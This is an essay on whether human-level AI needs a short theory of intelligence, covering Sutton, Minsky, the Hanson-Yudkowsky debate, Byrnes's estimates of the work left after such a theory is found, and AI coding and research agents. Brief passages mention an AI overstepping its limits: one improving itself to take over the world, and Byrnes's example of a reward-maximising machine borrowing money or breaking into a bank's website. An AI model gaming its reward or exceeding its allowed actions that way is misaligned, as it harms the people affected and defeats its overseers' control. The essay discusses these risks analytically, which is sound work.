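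Biologists have objected to the arithmetic itself. PZ Myers replied to Kurzweil that DNA contains tools and switches that cells use as they respond to one another, and that the brain emerges from those interactions rather than from a design in the DNA. A stretch of DNA that codes for a protein, for instance, gives only the order of the amino acids, and the chain folds under physical forces without further instructions. A programmer who copied the DNA would have to supply the physics as well. As with Hutter's AIXI, the length of the program depends on the computer that runs it, which in this case is a living cell.

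Myers's objection makes it hard to treat 775 megabytes as a strict limit. But it doesn't suggest any particular larger number, and much of what a cell supplies has little to do with thinking. Yeast has no brain, yet it copies DNA and makes proteins in much the same way as human cells.

Upbringing supplies information too. A child hears tens of millions of words and sees far more than it hears, so the contents of an adult's mind needn't fit in the genome's 775 megabytes. That is a problem for anyone hoping to describe an educated adult briefly, but not for someone looking only for the child's way of learning, as Turing was with his child machine.

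### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped at first and was satisfying to do, but later the programs stopped improving. More general methods, search and learning, then did better with a lot more computing power. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

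Deep Blue is an awkward example of the lesson because it relied on hand-made chess knowledge as well as an enormous search. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, fits much better. DeepMind gave it the rules and a general learning method, and after some hours of playing against itself on thousands of specialised chips, it beat the best conventional chess program. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied to Sutton within a week that people still put much ingenuity into the "general" methods. Image-recognition networks, for example, worked so well partly because their designers had built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the image.

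Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and told researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other people. He said they should build in only the methods that let a machine discover such things for itself. So the essay supports a short theory of learning but rules out a short theory of what an intelligent machine will have learned.

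Sutton doesn't think today's developers have the right learning method, either. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, wrote that AI had relied too much on text and other data from people, and should learn mainly from the results of its own actions. Later that year, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called language models a dead end. He argued that they learn to imitate what people say, and have no goal of their own that would let them find out from the world whether they were right. He suspected they would become another case of the bitter lesson, because so much of what they know comes from people. In 2022 he and two colleagues at the University of Alberta had published a twelve-step research plan. Even in Sutton's view, then, a simple theory of intelligence would need several ideas that nobody had yet worked out.

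### No single trick

MIT's AI laboratory also started out looking for general principles. Its *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, written for the American military's research agency, said that "the search for principles of intelligent behavior" united the laboratory's various goals. But the laboratory's leaders were losing faith in methods that treat every subject alike. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) preferred knowledge of what works in a particular subject to such "uniform procedures".

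In his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, or agents, none of them intelligent. When a child builds a tower, one agent looks for a block, another grasps it and another puts it on top, while others decide when to start and stop. Minsky wrote that "the trick is that there is no trick", and that human intelligence comes from the variety of these agents.

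One of Minsky's examples comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget. An adult pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one in front of a five-year-old, who says there is now more water. A few years later the same child says the amount is the same. Minsky proposed that the younger child has an agent that judges by height, and that this agent usually overrides the others. The older child has also acquired a kind of manager. When the height agent's answer is "more" and the width agent's is "less", the manager disregards both and uses the answer of an agent that has recorded that nobody added any water. On this account, the child becomes cleverer by reorganising agents it already has, without discovering any general law of quantity.

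This is a plausible story, and Minsky told hundreds like it. They describe how a mind might work without a central principle. But he never used them to build a machine that could do what a child does, so they can't show that our minds work that way. A brain with one good learning method might also end up with a collection of agents like his, because it would have to learn about height, width and pouring at different times.

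Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had helped found the institute now called MIRI, gave a different argument against a single principle. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He compared its parts to organs. A person without a heart dies rather than becoming slightly less efficient, and he thought a mind that lacked one of its main parts would similarly fail to work at all. He called the hope of finding one equation behind everything "physics envy". Physicists win prizes for discovering what things are made of at the lowest level, but people already know that computer programs are made of ones and zeroes. Knowing this helps a programmer no more than knowing that bicycles are made of atoms helps someone build one.

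Yudkowsky also noticed that the methods AI researchers kept reusing, including neural networks, were ones that somebody could set up in an afternoon without a large existing system. Researchers might therefore favour simple methods because they are convenient, not because intelligence is simple. He accepted that neural networks could learn to solve any problem where small improvements lead steadily towards a solution, given enough computing power. Such problems turned out to include far more than most people expected in 2002, including writing essays and computer programs. This counts against his view that methods like neural networks could only help to build a larger system, though language models may have developed many specialised parts during training.

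In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Subhomoy Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, argues that general intelligence depends on many principles. He lists 23 requirements, including that a system's words must connect to the world as well as to other words. He argues that descriptions in computing, anthropology, law and economics can't be translated into one another, so progress on one requirement doesn't carry over to the rest, and no single advance can produce AGI. This doesn't follow, because one learning method might meet several requirements whose descriptions have nothing in common. Nobody can translate contract law into biology either, but evolution didn't need a separate advance for contracts, because people with general-purpose brains invented them. Bakshi himself expects that some of his requirements will reduce to others.

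### Architecture or content

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, mainly about whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts and some later ones. Much of the argument depended on what makes a mind powerful. Hanson distinguished a mind's content, its many small and separable features, from its architecture, the important features that can't easily be separated. In a program that plans journeys, the fact that a certain bridge closes on Sundays is content, while the way the program stores and combines such facts is architecture.

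Hanson thought most of the power lay in content. He agreed with Lenat that machines learn slowly because they know so little, and he admired Cyc for that reason. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood the key ideas of modern office computing before almost anyone else, and planned to use his team's tools to build better tools. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

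In a later post he compared minds to cities. The land around New York was worth trillions of dollars because of how people had organised what was on it, but nobody had a deep theory of why it worked so well. He didn't expect a genius to discover one and build a vastly better city, because a city works well mostly by getting a lot of details right. He also calculated that twenty deep insights, each making an AI twice as effective, would improve it by a factor of 2^20, about a million. He thought even this would be nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the whole world, and he saw no sign in the history of AI that such insights come that often.

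Yudkowsky replied that a problem always looks like a mass of details to people who don't understand it. Alchemists memorised long lists of what acids do to metals and thought their work was merely difficult, not knowing that they lacked chemistry. Once scientists had it, the work became much easier. He also compared human brains with chimpanzee brains, which have a very similar design and about a quarter of the volume. He reasoned that if such a small change gave people so much more power, changes in design can matter enormously.

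Hanson granted that insights were powerful, but said that some systems are a mass of details, and that mastering them means mastering the details. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was confusing two questions, because compact insights might exist even if nobody was likely to find them soon.

Like Deutsch's argument from DNA, the chimpanzee argument shows little about how much is already in the chimpanzee. It also attributes to brain design things that content may explain. Bakshi cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that people are distinctive because they copy one another so faithfully that knowledge accumulates over generations. A person raised without that knowledge would have the same brain design as everyone else but wouldn't build a spacecraft.

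They also argued about Cyc. Yudkowsky suggested replacing every English word in it with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well after such a change, but he thought the test would show that Cyc contained almost no knowledge of the real world. Hanson objected that people couldn't hold a conversation either if somebody swapped all their words for nonsense. That is true, but they could still cook dinner, which seems to be Yudkowsky's point.

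Yudkowsky's emphasis had changed since 2002, when he warned researchers against treating AI like physics and expecting one discovery to explain everything. By 2008 his favourite comparison was with the sciences of stars, chemistry and life, where such discoveries had been made. The two views are compatible, because chemistry has a short theory of atoms and a very long list of compounds, and he still thought the human brain was a haphazard product of evolution. In the debate he described his central question as how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights", and he expected more of it to compress than Hanson did.

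Language models have since partly supported both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson was right that a capable AI would need a vast amount of content. He also expected that, if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge. Instead, developers used a general learning method to extract knowledge from ordinary text, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view that it is better to generate knowledge than to be told it. Yet the method came from the neural-network tradition, whose followers Yudkowsky had accused of trying to build intelligence without understanding it.

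### Could there be no theory at all?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go further than Minsky or Hanson. They think nobody will ever have an adequate theory of intelligence, short or long, and that AGI is therefore impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith 2026) restates an argument from their 2022 book. They argue that a computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model. The brain and its surroundings are complex systems, which mathematics can model only partially and for limited purposes. Without an adequate model, nobody can write the algorithm, so a faster computer would not help.

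Their main technical idea is that such systems are non-ergodic, which roughly means that averages don't tell you what will happen in a particular case. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. Across many players who start with $100, the average after one round is

($150 + $60) ÷ 2 = $105

But someone who wins once and loses once, in either order, has

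$100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = $90

The players' average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round because a few very lucky players raise it, while the typical player loses about 5 per cent a round and ends up with almost nothing. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning depends on future cases coming from the same distribution as the training examples. People and their surroundings keep changing in ways that depend on what has already happened, so no collection of past examples can be representative.

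Landgrebe and Smith answer two common objections. The first is that mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range. But the proof shows only that suitable settings exist, not that training will find them. The second is that physics may allow a computer to simulate a brain. They don't deny that this is possible in principle, but they say nobody can get the model, because programmers would need equations and a starting state for roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could measure.

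The second answer is a good reply to anyone who treats a proof that something is possible as a plan for doing it. But the gamble is a poor example of something mathematics can't handle, since two lines of arithmetic describe it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith admit that real complex systems aren't like the gamble, so they need to show separately that nobody can model those systems well enough. They also say that people respond sensibly to new situations without preparation. If brains can do this without an accurate model of everything around them, a machine may not need one either. Evolution also produced the brain without a mathematical model of anything.

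William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also teaches, had already argued in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that the book shows at most a practical limit of present mathematical techniques. To prove that AGI is impossible, he argues, it would also have to rule out techniques that nobody has invented yet. He found that it didn't even cover the existing ones, since it lists three kinds of logic that a computer can handle and he could name three more. He also noticed that the book comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model, while the textbook it cites for the idea calls complex systems algorithmic.

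Rapaport doubts that AGI needs a perfect model. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car that has fewer and less serious ones would be good enough. A machine can use whatever method works, without copying a brain in detail, as long as its results fall within the human range.

The 2026 restatement doesn't close this gap. Landgrebe and Smith now base their argument on the models being unobtainable in practice, but still conclude that no machine will ever achieve AGI. Practical limits can change, as protein folding showed. Their argument is more useful as a reason to doubt that anyone will write down a complete account of a human mind, which Sutton and Minsky also doubted.

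### A short rule and a long mind

Much of this disagreement is about two different things: the rule by which a machine learns and what the machine is like once it has learned. The rule could be short even if a full description of the trained machine would be enormous.

Small language models show how far apart they can be. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has published a program called nanoGPT, which can train a copy of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Its main files have about 600 lines, or roughly 25 kilobytes. The trained model has 124 million adjustable values, which take up 248 megabytes at two bytes each, so it is about ten thousand times as long as the program that made it. GPT-3, from 2020, works in much the same way and has 175 billion values. That is 350 gigabytes, about 450 times the size of the human genome. (The 600 lines also call on a large library of other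 people's code, much as DNA relies on a cell.)

This distinction makes the views of several writers above compatible. Sutton was talking about the rule when he recommended simple methods, and about the result when he called the contents of minds irredeemably complex. Minsky's agents and Hanson's content describe the result. The genome limits what a child starts with, but we can learn little about the adult from it. Lenat gave up on writing a short description of an educated mind, but that is no reason to give up on a short rule for producing one.

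In one sense, the program and data that produced a trained model are a description of it. For language models this description isn't very short, because the data are a large part of what people have written. For AlphaZero it is short, because the rules of chess and the learning method fit in a few pages and the machine generates all its own games. But nobody could tell from those pages how AlphaZero would play a particular position without running the training, so a short description of this kind is enough to build the machine while explaining very little about it.

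The distinction doesn't settle whether any short rule is enough for human-level AI. Nobody has trained a machine to that level with 600 lines of code, and developers of the leading models now train them in several stages and put a great deal of work into choosing data and designing practice tasks. If Zador is right, even a good learning rule may need a starting point that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. A programmer would then have to discover both the rule and the starting point, or find a substitute for the starting point, such as a very large amount of text.

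It is also debatable whether a learning rule counts as a theory of intelligence. Marr wanted a theory to explain what a machine computes and why that solves the problem. Researchers can say exactly what the first stage of a language model's training does: it adjusts the model's values so that it predicts the next piece of text better. They can't derive from this which abilities the model will end up with, or explain in much detail why prediction should produce them. By Marr's standard, they know what the training computes but only part of why it works.

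## Once the theory was known, how much work would remain?

If somebody discovered a short rule by which a machine could learn everything a person can, human-level AI would follow soon only if the remaining work were routine. Few of the people who expect it to be routine have estimated how much there would be, but Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, has. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that once a new kind of AI starts to produce impressive results, its developers will need at most about 30 more person-years to reach superintelligence. He uses "superintelligence" to mean a machine that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.

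### The algorithm that Byrnes thinks is missing

Byrnes doesn't expect language models ever to do everything people can do. For example, he doesn't expect one to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He thinks they lack a learning algorithm that the brain has. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. In his view, the cortex starts out more or less random and learns vision, language, movement and reasoning by a single method. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories about what the layers do, but these contradict one another, and the simulations built on them can't do anything useful.

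The third post of Byrnes's series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem, mostly cortex, builds knowledge and skills. The Steering Subsystem, mostly the brainstem and hypothalamus, supplies innate drives such as hunger and curiosity and sends signals that reward or discourage what the Learning Subsystem does. A machine would need some version of both. In 2026 Byrnes added that the training by reward could be quite ordinary, as long as the machine had a better way to learn and keep revising a model of the world. He won't describe that method in detail because he thinks the world isn't ready for such machines. If he is right, he has good reason to withhold it, but outsiders then can't check whether the algorithm he has in mind is as simple as he says.

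The theory Byrnes wants is only a rule for learning, not a full explanation of the brain. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished* (2022), he called understanding the brain well enough to build something like it "dramatically easier" than understanding it completely. He loosely compared the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network. People routinely train such networks without being able to say what each connection in the finished network does.

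Byrnes's series divides the work of building a working machine into three jobs: working out the learning algorithm, designing a steering system for it, and writing, speeding up, debugging and training the program. He suspects that a steering system with a few simple drives would be enough to make the machine capable. It would need curiosity, at least early on, and probably something that directs its attention to people, or it might spend all its time finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. With existing tools, it is trivial to write a program that detects human speech well enough for this purpose. Byrnes writes that a competent researcher might get the steering right in a couple of attempts, or that it might turn out to be extremely hard.

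He expects the third job, which starts once the algorithm is fully specified, to take "only a couple years". He thinks superintelligent brain-like AI is 5 to 25 years away, though he is quite unsure. By his estimates, then, most of that time would be spent working out the theory.

### From unimpressive to superhuman

The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers a different stretch of work from the couple of years in the series. It counts only work done after the new kind of AI can do impressive things that language models can't, such as useful research. Byrnes says getting to that point will take a lot of work, which the estimate excludes. He expects the stretch after that point to last two years at most, and thinks a single training run might take a machine from obscurity to superintelligence within a week.

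Thirty person-years is fifteen people working for two years. Byrnes contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, in which language models develop into superintelligence. He estimates that crossing the same gap in their scenario takes millions of person-years of research, at least 30,000 times as many.

The two sides differ partly because they have different ideas of what the research is for. Today, a company that wants to use AI for a specialised kind of industrial design has to adapt the AI to the job. Many AI researchers expect future AIs to do the adapting. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to do it, because one design of human brain can handle every profession. A person can get better at driving an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without any change to the brain's design.

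Byrnes also thinks language models are a misleading guide to how hard it is to surpass human level. They become capable quickly by imitating what people have written, but he expects them to struggle beyond existing human knowledge, where each further improvement takes a great deal of work. A brain-like machine would have to reach human understanding without such imitation, as AlphaZero did at chess. Byrnes argues that a method able to do that would keep improving with slightly more research and a longer training run. After that, its owners could add more artificial neurons, run it faster and make copies.

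A reader who replied to *Foom & Doom 1* looked at a training run of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that preceded AlphaZero. Between the fifteenth and the fortieth hour, the program went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best. That took less than three times the computing power it had used up to then, which supports Byrnes's view. But the reader thought that a single run understates how much computing power the later stages need, and estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much. Go programs that relied on other methods had also taken years to get through the human range. And Go is easy to practise, since a computer can play millions of games against itself and the winner is always clear.

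### A few weeks on ten chips

If each training run took years, even a perfect theory would lead to a working machine slowly. Byrnes expects runs to take a couple of weeks. He guesses that human-level AI could learn from scratch on something like one graphics card of the sort people buy for games, using a thousandth of the computation that developers spent on language models in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, from that period, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so his machine would need

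2 × 10^25 ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10^22 operations

He thinks that researchers would in practice use about ten H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so ten of them would take

2 × 10^22 ÷ 10^16 = 2 × 10^6 seconds, or 23 days

Training rarely uses more than about half of a chip's top speed, so six or seven weeks is more realistic. His figures therefore roughly agree with each other, though they all rest on his opinion of what the brain computes.

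Another way to estimate the computation is to start from a human life. In a long 2020 study of how much computing power advanced AI might need, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10^24 operations to train an adult. Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* explains that Cotra gave this figure very little weight, partly because it doesn't fit what is known about the size and training of existing neural networks, but Byrnes gives it much more weight.

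Even Cotra's lifetime figure of 10^24 operations is fifty times higher than the one implied by *Foom & Doom 1*. Ten H100s at full speed would need more than three years to do that many operations, but a thousand would need twelve days. According to the same reader who brought up AlphaGo Zero, 3 × 10^23 operations cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, a run of 10^24 would cost around $670,000. So if Byrnes is wrong by a factor of fifty, a company could still afford the run that works. The hundred failed runs before it would cost $67 million, which might be harder for a company to pay and would certainly be harder for the people in basements whom he worries about.

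Another reader objected that counting operations is the wrong way to compare chips with brains. A brain has an enormous number of connections, many of them over long distances, and a chip that has to fetch numbers from memory before multiplying them may spend most of its time waiting. The reader estimated that matching one brain would take 5,000 graphics processors, but the figure came from a chatbot and the reader hadn't checked it. Moving data does slow down many programs today, so the general point is sound. But the number of chips a brain-like algorithm would need depends on whether programmers can rearrange the algorithm to suit the chips. If they can't, somebody will have to design a new chip, which can take years, as it did for Deep Blue's team.

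Learning also takes experience, some of which is slow to acquire. Byrnes assumes that a machine could learn more than a hundred times as fast as a child, through faster chips and many copies learning side by side. At a hundred times the speed, twenty years of growing up would take about ten weeks, and his figure of a couple of weeks would require a speedup closer to five hundred. Such speeds are plausible for reading or games, but it is harder to see how a machine could learn to run a company that fast, since customers take time to decide whether they want the product. A simulated company would respond faster, but somebody would first have to build a simulation good enough to learn from.

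### The thirty-page guide

The reader who estimated the costs raised a good objection to Byrnes. They pointed out that the language models he wants to replace also have a simple core, which you could explain in a guide of about thirty pages, but that it still took many years of research to get from there to the models of 2025. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, writes in *Large language models are general but not that general* that people have to make a lot of decisions by hand and engineer the training data to improve a leading model. He expects the piecemeal improvements to keep coming quickly, but also to take "many more years of hard work".

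The same might happen to a new algorithm. Researchers would probably first get an inefficient version working on a large cluster of chips, then improve it. The reader suggested that, to match top human experts, an early version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime. How long would it take to remove that factor of a thousand?

Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast language models have become more efficient. In all of them, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. A thousand is about 2^10, so removing it takes ten halvings:

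10 × 6 months = 5 years

10 × 8 months = 6 years and 8 months

At that pace, the work would take about three times as long as the two years Byrnes allows.

He doesn't accept that a brain-like algorithm would improve at that pace. He considers the usual story of a long series of small improvements somewhat misleading even for language models. To the extent that it is true, he attributes it to their reliance on huge amounts of data and computing power, which a brain-like machine wouldn't share. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives him some support. It lists better data as well as better algorithms among the reasons developers need less computing power than before, and calls the common name for this, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer. If developers made much of the progress by choosing better text, a machine that learns from its own experience may not need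 that work, but its developers would have to arrange the experience instead. Even with a good learning algorithm, human children need many hours of help from parents and teachers to reach adult competence.

Byrnes also asks the other side what would cause the delay. If the machine needed only more neurons or faster chips to become superhuman, researchers could supply them quickly. The obstacle would have to be something that allows the machine to be impressive but keeps it from being superhuman, even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. He adds that about 100,000 papers already describe the brain in great detail, so once researchers understood the outline, they could look up whatever trick they were missing.

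One of the readers described a way progress could be slow. Evolution improves animals in small steps, and each step generally has to be useful when it appears, so the brain's algorithm may consist of, say, twenty separate innovations that each make the animal a little smarter. Researchers might find six, build a machine that is as capable as an unskilled worker or ruinously expensive to run, and then spend many years finding the other fourteen.

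Somebody else replied that people who copy a finished design don't have to repeat the steps that led to it. Engineers arrived at the modern steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked. But if you take a modern one apart and copy it piece by piece, the copy may do nothing until you add the last piece. Byrnes agreed that his machine might stay useless until nearly all of it was in place, because it would need the parts that matter for intelligence even to beat language models at anything.

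This is a good defence of a short interval between impressive and superhuman AI, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of work. If the brain uses twenty innovations and a machine needs all of them before it impresses anyone, the years spent developing them come before Byrnes's starting point. Whether those years come after "the theory" depends on whether the theory includes all twenty innovations or only the central one.

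### How would anyone know that the theory was right?

Byrnes gives a reason to doubt what both sides have assumed so far, that researchers would have the theory before the engineering began. He says that if a theory of the cortex were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a simulation able to do everything the cortex does, from seeing to founding companies. That is a demanding test, and researchers could not run it without building the simulation.

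A team might program a promising theory, train the machine for seven weeks, and get something that can barely recognise a cup. The theory may be wrong. But the machine may also be changing its internal values too much after each mistake, the practice tasks may be too hard to start with, seven weeks may be too short, or someone may have typed a plus instead of a minus. The team can learn about the theory from the result only if they have done the engineering well.

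Something like this happened with neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for working out how much each value in a network contributed to an error. It is still the basis of training. For much of the next 25 years, networks with many layers performed disappointingly, and many good researchers concluded the approach was a dead end. The Toronto group's success in 2012 depended on graphics cards, a much larger collection of labelled images, and several adjustments to how the network learned. The central theory had been available for 26 years, but until then nobody could be sure it was the right one.

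Byrnes expects the next theory to come from researchers who play with small models and publish the results, so they will be programming all along. By the time they know they have the right algorithm, they may already have done much of the engineering. That would make the remaining work as short as he says. It would also conflict with Deutsch's version of the claim, which suggests that theorists can find the theory first and then hand it to the programmers.

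### Essential and accidental difficulty

One way to sort the remaining work comes from *No Silver Bullet* (1986), an essay by Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system. Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essential ones and accidental ones, by which he meant incidental. The essential part is working out the concepts: what the program should do, what data it keeps, and how its pieces affect one another. The accidental part is expressing those concepts in a programming language and getting the result to run on a machine.

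Brooks thought that programmers had already removed most of the accidental difficulty. They no longer wrote out a machine's instructions one by one, or waited until the next day to see whether a program had worked. He predicted that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade, and he supported this with arithmetic. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of the total and an invention removes all of it, productivity rises by a factor of

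1 ÷ (1 − a)

When *a* is one half, that is a factor of two. A factor of ten would require *a* to be nine tenths, and Brooks didn't believe it was close to that. Automatic programming was one of the hopes he examined and doubted.

In these terms, a SMOP such as the Jargon File's COBOL compiler has only accidental difficulty left. People who say that human-level AI will be a simple matter of programming assume that the same would be true of AI once a theory of intelligence was known.

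A theory would remove some of the essential difficulty, and quite possibly the worst of it. If Byrnes's algorithm were written out in full, programmers would know how the machine should learn, but they would still have to decide what to reward it for. Byrnes gives the example of a programmer who wants a machine to make money, so rewards it whenever a certain bank balance goes up. The code for this is short, and he thinks it would work until the machine became clever enough to borrow the money or break into the bank's website. The difficulty is in working out what goal the machine should have, not in writing the code, and a theory of learning doesn't supply that goal. Byrnes thinks this problem is much harder than the last steps to superintelligence, and that nobody yet knows how to write any reward that would reliably keep such a machine under control.

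So his estimate of 30 person-years is for building an extremely capable machine, not necessarily one that anybody would want. If "human-level AI" has to mean a machine that does the work people ask of it, then by his own account the theory leaves a large part of the essential difficulty unsolved.

Training runs, chips and data don't fit either of Brooks's categories very well, because he was writing about software that people designed line by line. They resemble his accidental difficulties in that they are separate from the concept of the program, but better programming languages, which reduce accidental difficulties, don't make chip factories cheaper.

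### Half a million lines in eleven days

Machines can now do much of the coding, whatever share of the work that is. A good test case, very close to the compiler in the Jargon File, is a port of Bun, a widely used tool for running programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In July 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, described the port, which was made with AI, took 11 days and came to 535,496 lines.

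535,496 lines ÷ 11 days ≈ 48,700 lines a day

A programmer who finished 100 lines every working day, a respectable rate for software that has to be reliable, would need 21 years to produce roughly half a million lines, a job that now takes less than two weeks. Hackers would have called it a SMOP, or "simple matter of programming".

A port is also a nearly ideal job for a machine. The old program already embodies every decision about what the new one should do, so in Brooks's terms almost all of the difficulty is accidental. Anyone in doubt about a detail can run both versions and compare them. Programmers building human-level AI would have no earlier version to compare theirs with except people, whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

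Machines write other code besides ports. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared programs in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic sells Claude and did the counting itself, but even if the true figure were half as high, the change over fifteen months would be large. The figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the work, because it doesn't show who decided what the code should do or how long people spent checking that it worked.

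Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads hadn't risen to match the increase in releases.

Brooks's arithmetic can give a rough idea of why. Suppose that writing code takes up a share *f* of the work behind a release, that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. For releases to rise by a factor of 1.3,

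1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ 2.8) = 1.3

f ≈ 0.36

On these assumptions, coding was a little over a third of the job. If it became instantaneous, releases would rise by only 56 per cent, because the other 64 per cent of the work would remain. The calculation is crude, since it uses the largest increase that Demirer and his colleagues found and treats more activity as more speed. But it shows how a large gain in coding can lead to only a modest gain in finished software, which is roughly what Brooks would have predicted.

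Releases may catch up as people reorganise their work around the new tools. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners at first just replaced the steam engine with one big motor.

### Can the machines do the research as well?

If AI could also carry out the experiments by which researchers turn a theory into a working system, a much larger share of the work would become fast. Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested this in July 2026 in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers hadn't been published yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering, but the people who wrote the original papers examined both results and rejected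 them.

Kirgis and his colleagues repeated one of the two projects with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and got a similar outcome, so the problem wasn't unique to Claude. Two papers are still a very small sample. The judges had also spent months on the same questions and had their own ideas about what made a good answer, which may have made them harsh. Most human researchers who submit to NeurIPS are rejected too.

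The agents could write the programs and run the experiments, which would have been impressive a few years earlier, but they didn't produce a result that experts in the question would accept. In the imaginary case of the machine that can barely recognise a cup, such agents could test a hundred explanations overnight, but somebody would still have to notice if all the tests relied on the same wrong assumption.

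Byrnes expects people to discover the new algorithm with help from language models, which he puts in the same class as earlier research aids such as search engines and libraries of ready-made code. Many other researchers disagree. AI agents have improved so quickly that a result from the middle of 2026 can't settle the question for long.

The table lists the work that would remain if someone published Byrnes's algorithm tomorrow, and what AI had changed by autumn 2026.

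| Work left | What the theory would contribute | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the program | An exact description to work from | Cheap, especially where tests can catch mistakes |
| Choosing settings and filling in details | Depends on how detailed it is | Agents can run the trials, but every trial uses computing time |
| Judging what an experiment has shown | Some idea of what to expect | Still unreliable in the two cases that Kirgis and colleagues tested |
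| Providing data or practice tasks | A list of what the machine needs | Cheaper for tasks that take place inside a computer |
| Chips and training time | Sets the amount, which might be small | Little, because the chips still have to do the calculations |
| Deciding what to reward | Very little | Very little |

Writing the program would be the smallest part of the remaining work. A group with a full description of the algorithm could probably have working code within weeks. How long the rest took would depend mainly on how many attempts the group needed. Using Byrnes's figures for computation, and assuming ten chips running at half speed, each attempt would take between six and seven weeks. Ten failures in a row would use up fifteen months of his two years. The group could rent more chips and make all ten attempts at once, but that would help only if it could predict the mistakes it would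 otherwise discover from each failure.

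## Can the machine be built before the theory exists?

Byrnes's programmers would begin with a full description of how the machine learns, but other people may not have to wait for one. Although McCarthy wanted a theory, he conceded that a learning system might reach human level without anybody understanding how. If he was right, the third premise is false, and people could build the machine before they find the theory, or without ever finding it.

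Engineers have often worked in that order, though they usually knew more at the start than the popular stories suggest.

### Steam and flight

Engineers built the steam engine and improved it enormously before thermodynamics existed. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, had an engine pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. Around 1770 John Smeaton built a small experimental engine, ran about 130 tests on it, and used the results to get nearly twice as much work from a bushel of coal as ordinary engines did. James Watt's engines roughly doubled that. Sadi Carnot published the first general account of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, and thermodynamics took roughly its modern form around 1850.

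But Newcomen's engine did depend on the discovery, by seventeenth-century experimenters, that air exerts pressure. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the pressure of the air outside pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Denis Papin had described a piston driven this way in 1690. Some people therefore knew why such an engine would move long before anyone knew why it burned so much coal, though historians disagree about how much of this earlier work Newcomen had heard of.

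Thermodynamics added a limit. In its modern form, it gives the largest share of the heat that any engine can turn into work, with temperatures counted from absolute zero:

1 − (temperature of the condenser ÷ temperature of the boiler)

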